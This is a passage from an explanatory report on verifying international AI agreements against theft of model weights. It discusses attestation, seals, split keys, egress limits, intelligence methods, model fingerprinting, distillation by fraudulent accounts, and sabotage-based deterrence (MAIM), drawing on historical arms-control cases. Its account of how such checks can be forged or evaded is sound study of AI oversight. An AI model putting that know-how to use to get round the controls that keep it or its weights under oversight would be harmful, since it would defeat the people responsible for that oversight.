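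That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly worries about hackers on the internet. A dishonest host state owns the building and can open any server in it, so attestation is weakest against the party that the verifying state in a treaty most needs to check. That state also has to trust the manufacturer. China would have to believe that the American government had never obtained Nvidia's keys, by court order or otherwise, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei and the Chinese government.

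### Enclosures and shared keys

A tamper-evident enclosure could make physical attacks harder to hide. One kind has a mesh of fine wires in its walls, so that drilling through them breaks a circuit and erases the keys inside. Another has a random surface pattern that inspectors photograph and check against the photo on their next visit.

Seals and enclosures have a poor record against skilled attackers. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found ways to defeat all of them, mostly quickly and cheaply. AI servers also need frequent repairs. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed most of them to faulty hardware. Not every fault requires opening a machine, but technicians at a site that size would regularly have a good reason to break the seals. Cankaya includes seals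 only as an extra layer and assumes that guards, cameras or sensors will also watch the equipment.

Governments could also split control of the weights by dividing the decryption key among several custodians. The custodians could let the developer use the model by releasing the key only to a chip whose attestation shows that it is running approved software. The developer's engineers would never hold the key. But anyone who could forge an attestation would also get the key, and the custodians could not take it back.

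Requiring several approvals does little good if all the approvers see the same false information. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to approve large transfers. They had altered the web page where approvers reviewed transactions so that it showed a routine transfer. Each custodian of a model's key would therefore need separate equipment, preferably from a different supplier, to check what they were approving.

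### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines several of these devices with evidence from people. It describes six layers, each of which could in theory confirm compliance on its own. The paper covers rules on large-scale use of AI chips (thousands running for months), so the last column below applies its layers to a different problem.

| Layer | Main weakness | Use against theft of weights |
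|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Untrusted suppliers, and existing chips may need replacing | Could restrict which machines can decrypt the weights |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Could reveal large transfers if they cover every outgoing line |
| Sensors such as power meters | Need trusted computers to analyse the results | Almost none, since copying a file uses very little power |
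| Whistleblowers | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could reveal a deliberate leak |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie without being caught | Could reveal a deliberate leak |
| National intelligence | Hard for other countries to check | Could find a stolen copy abroad |

Six layers help because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it less than 5 percent of the time (0.6⁶). But if an outside hacker committed a theft, the power meters would register nothing and the staff would have nothing to report. That leaves three layers, or fewer if the developer's chips have no usable security features, and three layers would miss the theft about 22 percent of the time.

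The verification layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The paper calls for openly published chip designs for confidential computing, better tamper-proof server enclosures and small computing clusters that two rivals can guard together. Researchers also still need a way to confirm, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster did only the work its owner declared. Many of these devices do not exist yet, and few have faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

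### What stays outside every design

All of these devices protect a known site only from the day they are installed. They cannot reveal copies made earlier. They also cannot monitor a site that the host never declared, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave aside. Within a known site, the gateway monitors only data sent over cables, so guards must still search people at the door to stop them from carrying out a drive.

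Employees can take research ideas with them in their heads without copying any model weights. This happens through ordinary job changes as well as spying, and egress limits were not meant to prevent it.

A rival can also imitate a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The answers were genuine, so a check for hidden data would have passed them. Rinberg and colleagues note that preventing distillation requires an entirely different set of defences. Developers can limit how much each customer asks and verify who the customers are. The resulting copy is usually worse than the original, but a treaty meant to limit the spread of dangerous abilities would still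 have to address distillation, even though it doesn't involve moving the weights.

### Does more assurance mean more exposure?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, but they could also spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this episode to argue that AI monitoring faces the same conflict in a worse form.

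Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict what inspectors see, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI makes this cycle harder to escape, because a rival can store harmless-looking reports about chip use and analyse them years later with better tools. A series of these reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or its machines break down.

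He proposes that monitoring should have "filterability", meaning the inspected state can confirm that inspectors received only the answer to the agreed question. An egress limit suits this well because a daily yes or no on whether traffic stayed below the limit gives the verifying state at most 365 bits a year, whereas exact daily totals could show how quickly the developer's business was growing. Inspectors can't learn anything about content from the hashes in the tap design, but they could estimate the amount of traffic from the number of hashes, so the host might want to add dummy hashes to keep the flow constant.

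Zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting a developer prove that an answer came from a particular model without showing anyone the model. But Rinberg and colleagues put the time for a proof at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token at present, for models the size of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. At 1,000 seconds per token, a proof for a 500-token answer would take nearly six days. That might be acceptable for an occasional sample, and Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible later replacement for the sealed room. Daley accepts that they can limit what an exchange of data reveals, but notes that researchers have so far measured and reduced such leaks in only six narrow tasks, and that nobody has shown this to work for a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

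Daley's objection was to limits on training, where a verifying state needs to know what the chips are doing. It has less force against an egress limit, because the question is simpler and the host can see every bit the verifying state receives. It has much more force against the physical checks the limit depends on. To be sure there is no second cable, inspectors have to walk through the building, and they will learn its layout, its power supply and the habits of its guards, which cryptography cannot hide from them.

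A host could reduce this exposure by keeping the weights in a small, purpose-built building that contains nothing else sensitive. Inspectors from the verifying state could watch the construction from the start, while the walls are still open and cables are easy to trace. The building would still need enough chips to run the model for its customers, so this would be easiest for models that a developer offers to only a few users or has not yet released.

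## Can intelligence agencies learn what inspectors cannot?

A state that doubts what inspectors can learn inside a rival's laboratory can also use its intelligence services, which do not need the rival's permission. Arms control treaties call such methods national technical means. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* lists five that could help verify an agreement on AI: satellite images, whistleblowers, electricity use, customs records and financial records. Apart from whistleblowers, these mainly reveal large data centres. Copying a model's weights requires no new building and very little electricity, so an intelligence service looking for stolen weights would need other methods.

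| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the likely thieves | A theft that the victim has not noticed | Covers only the thieves whose networks or staff the service has penetrated |
| Looking for a stolen model in use | That a copy has left the developer | Misses copies that the thief runs in private |
| Reading the rival's own breach reports | Thefts that the developer found and disclosed | Misses all the others |
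| Questioning defectors | A deliberate leak, or a foreign service's success | Defectors are rare and may lie |
| Probing from outside | Carelessness, such as DeepSeek's open database | Going any further than looking is itself a break-in |

These methods could lower the floor on the probability of a compromise. In the earlier example, inspectors could not detect half of all possible compromises, so no number of clean checks could bring the probability below about 18 percent. Suppose an intelligence service independently has a 20 percent chance of learning about any compromise, including the kinds inspectors cannot detect. If it has heard of none, the floor falls to about 15 percent. If its chance is 50 percent and it has heard of none, the floor falls to about 10 percent.

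### Recognising a stolen model

In January 2024 an anonymous user published a language model called Miqu. Other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of the company's customers had leaked an old version of a Mistral model. Mistral could identify the model easily because the leaker had posted the weights online.

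Comparing weights does not always settle a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared a published Huawei model with an Alibaba model and reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of their weights. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model.

An intelligence service that can only question a model has less evidence to work with. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or on web pages that happened to contain many of them, and neither would involve stolen weights.

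A model that also reports its scores for every possible next token reveals more. It computes them by multiplying its internal state, a list of perhaps 8,000 numbers, by a fixed table of weights. There may be more than 100,000 scores, but because they all come from those 8,000 numbers, they can vary in at most 8,000 independent ways. Those ways depend on the table, so they differ from model to model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta proposed using them as a signature in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). An investigator would need about 8,000 full lists of scores to work out the signature of a model this size. A thief could change the signature by retraining the table, or keep the model private so that no one could collect the scores.

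An intelligence service would have to get into the thief's machines to find a private copy of stolen weights. It would also need something to compare the copy with, and the developer would hesitate to give a foreign spy agency even a partial description of its weights.

### The Dutch inside Cozy Bear

The best-known case of one intelligence service watching another's hackers began in the summer of 2014. The Dutch service AIVD got into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear, according to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*. The group worked in a university building near Moscow's Red Square. The Dutch also gained access to a security camera at the entrance to its room and compared pictures of visitors with pictures of known Russian spies. They concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, led the group.

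That November the Dutch saw the group attack the US State Department and alerted the National Security Agency (NSA). They told the Americans which servers the hackers were using to control their software inside the department. For 24 hours the Russians set up new servers as the Americans cut off the old ones, but the Americans eventually drove them out.

Inspectors visiting the State Department would have had to search its network for any traces the hackers had left, while the Dutch could watch the hackers at work and see their faces. After an apparent theft of weights, that kind of evidence could help show whether the host was robbed or gave them away.

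De Volkskrant relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources, and the AIVD declined to respond to its findings, but parts of the story were already public. In April 2017 the Washington Post reported that an unnamed Western ally had hacked the group's computers and cameras. The Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat* excerpts that article. The NSA's deputy director, Richard Ledgett, had said publicly that his agency could see the attackers "teeing up new things to do". The NSA corrected the date he had given and declined to comment on other details, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017).

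Even this access did not stop every attack. The hackers used their foothold in the State Department to trick a White House employee into giving them a password, then reached email servers containing some of President Obama's messages. In 2015 the Dutch watched them attack the Democratic Party, but the Americans took months to understand the warning.

De Volkskrant calls the original discovery something of a fluke and reports that the access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years. The SVR broke into SolarWinds in 2019, and a private company, FireEye, discovered the attack more than a year later. An intelligence service may therefore hear nothing about a theft because it has lost its access to the thieves.

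### The defectors from Biopreparat

Defectors exposed a much larger secret about germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no permanent team of inspectors. Daley attributes this partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the technology, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

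The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's founding members. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, to develop biological weapons. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff.

American intelligence agencies suspected that such a programme existed, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Satellites could photograph the suspected factories but not what was happening inside them. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the American estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they went beyond the evidence.

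Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told the US Congress that he had been Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years before he defected in 1992. He could describe the whole programme, including plans for using the weapons.

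After Pasechnik's defection, Soviet leaders agreed to let British and American experts visit selected sites. Staff memorised cover stories and hid whatever they could move. The visitors still saw chambers for testing how explosions spread germs, and far stricter containment than the declared research required. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

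Biopreparat is the strongest case for intelligence, because two defectors revealed what satellites and treaty declarations had not. But the first senior defector arrived 16 years after it was founded. Most of its scientists knew only about their own work, and the KGB spied on them constantly. A host government that secretly copied a model might need to tell only ten people, and a defection among ten people is much less likely than one among the 65,000 in the Soviet program. A defector from a foreign intelligence service could be more useful, because they might know about a theft the victim never noticed.

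Inspectors with enough access can also uncover a programme like this. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq gathered enough evidence to make the government admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. According to Smithson, this refutes the common view that biological inspections cannot work.

### The wrong conclusion about Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones. No such programmes or stockpiles turned up after the 2003 invasion. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission that later examined the agencies' judgments, wrote in its *Case Study* that "these assessments were all wrong."

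The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war and did not want Iraq to fool them again. They suspected that Iraq was still hiding weapons, which the WMD Commission considered a reasonable hypothesis. But this became a presumption, and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some took contrary evidence as a sign of better concealment.

For example, Iraq said it had bought high-strength aluminium tubes for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies nevertheless concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium and dismissed the rockets as a cover story.

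Bayes' rule shows the flaw in this reasoning. Suppose analysts are 90 percent sure that a state has a hidden programme, and inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding it if it exists. A search that finds nothing should lower the analysts' estimate to about 64 percent, and a second, independent one to about 26 percent. But analysts who believe the state can always hide its programme will expect every search to find nothing, so their estimate will stay at 90 percent.

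The inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 examined the country's records of buying, making and testing rockets, and correctly concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Robert Kelley, deputy for analysis on the IAEA's Iraq team, describes their work in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq*. The American search after the war reached the same conclusion. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, according to the United Nations.

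Kelley writes that the inspectors' findings did not reach American policymakers because the officials in between knew what their superiors wanted to hear. The WMD Commission blamed poor analysis and found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments. A British inquiry was surprised that officials had not re-evaluated their intelligence as inspectors kept finding nothing, according to a news report archived by the Global Policy Forum.

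The agencies also relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who supplied almost all their information about mobile biological weapons laboratories and had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports fitted what they already believed. The WMD Commission adds that daily reports on one subject can seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same source.

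Iraq's earlier habit of cheating and then retreating made it hard for analysts to believe its later statements, according to a 2006 CIA review quoted by Time. A host state with a record of deception could face similar distrust under an AI agreement. If the host had once concealed a theft, a verifying state might read every later clean inspection as proof that the host had become better at hiding thefts, which would leave the host no way to clear itself.

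### Discoveries that a state cannot use

In an agreement between the United States and China, each country's intelligence service is probably among the most dangerous thieves the other country's developers face. If Chinese hackers were inside an American laboratory, China would have excellent evidence that the laboratory was insecure. But reporting it would reveal the intrusion, end China's access and help the Americans fix the weakness. So a state that raises no concerns about a rival's laboratory may have found no problems or may already have access to the laboratory's files.

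A state that learns of another state's theft also has reason to keep quiet, since a warning may reveal how it knows. During the 2014 attack, the State Department shut down its email for a weekend, supposedly for maintenance. A former official told the Washington Post that this was a cover story to avoid alerting the Russians. American officials later told reporters about the Western ally's access, partly to prove that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. De Volkskrant reports that this angered the Dutch services and made them more cautious about sharing intelligence.

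A vague warning protects the source but leaves the victim with little to search for. If a warning names the stolen account and the hour of the theft, the victim can check it quickly, but the thief may work out where the information came from.

The host may not believe the warning either. A rival could falsely report an intruder to make a developer suspend a training run, or to see which systems its staff rush to protect. The planned incident channel between the United States and China could carry such warnings, but it would not make them more credible.

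Other countries have even less reason to accept a claim based on secret evidence. American intelligence agencies published little to support their finding that Russia had interfered in the election. A column in The Moscow Times (2018) suggests that they may have been unable to publish more because the secrets belonged to the Dutch.

Secrecy also makes it easier to use a claim as a pretext. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council he was presenting "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence", and repeated Curveball's story. A government that wanted to abandon an AI agreement, or to attack a rival's data centre, could claim to have secret evidence that the rival had lost control of its weights.

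### Giving intelligence to inspectors

An inspectorate can sometimes test a claim based on secret intelligence and produce evidence that other countries will accept, as the IAEA did with Iran. In 2005 the United States began showing the agency documents that appeared to come from an Iranian nuclear weapons programme, and Iran called them forgeries. The IAEA compared them with information from more than ten countries, its own findings, and interviews with people from the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. In November 2011 it judged the information "overall, credible" because the sources agreed on technical details, people, organisations and dates.

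This took about six years, and secrecy made the work harder. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it could not show Iran some documents because it had seen them but had no copies. Agreement between sources can also mislead if they all rely on one original source, and an inspectorate may not know where each government got its information.

Physical evidence is more convincing. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Other governments could then rely on the IAEA's laboratories instead of Israel's word.

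Inspectors can also expose false intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Kelley writes that the IAEA waited months for the documents behind this claim. Once they arrived, the leader of its Iraq team showed within hours that they were crude forgeries.

Under an AI agreement, a state could privately give the inspectorate a date, a stolen account name or the address of a machine that had received the weights. Inspectors could then search the developer's logs for that detail without revealing where it came from. Searching for a known detail would be much easier than looking for an unknown intruder, as Okta's investigators found when a customer gave them an IP address.

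If the inspectors found a match, they would have evidence that did not depend on the state that supplied the tip. If they found nothing, the tip might be false, or the developer might have deleted the logs. A rival could also invent tips to steer inspectors towards systems it wanted to learn about. To discourage this, the inspectorate could record how often each state's tips were right.

### Deterrence that depends on spying

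Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give intelligence a much larger role in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it produce an AI that could dominate everyone else. This could range from covert cyber attacks to air strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

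MAIM does not need a treaty or inspectors, but each state must know roughly how far its rivals have got. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Suppose a state's spies have a 40 percent chance of noticing a forbidden project in time, and sabotage works half the time. The project would have an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a government that expected it to bring a decisive advantage might accept those odds.

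Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but they may miss a better training method that needs fewer of them. More aggressive spying could give a clearer picture, but it could also provoke the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent. A government that treated secrecy as proof of a dangerous project, as some American analysts did with Iraq, might also attack a harmless one.

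The proposal is also hard to combine with strong weight security. A foreign spy who can follow a training run from inside the developer's network has compromised that network, and may be able to copy the weights too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want developers to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A developer could do that and still be vulnerable to a great power's spies, who are far more capable. But if it could keep out even the most capable states, as Scher and Thiergart's version of an agreement would require, its rivals would lose the view of its progress that MAIM depends on. They would need another source of information, such as inspectors or the monitoring devices described earlier.

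MAIM would do little about stolen weights. A state can delay a project by attacking the data centre where the model is being trained, but the attack would not affect a finished copy running in another country.
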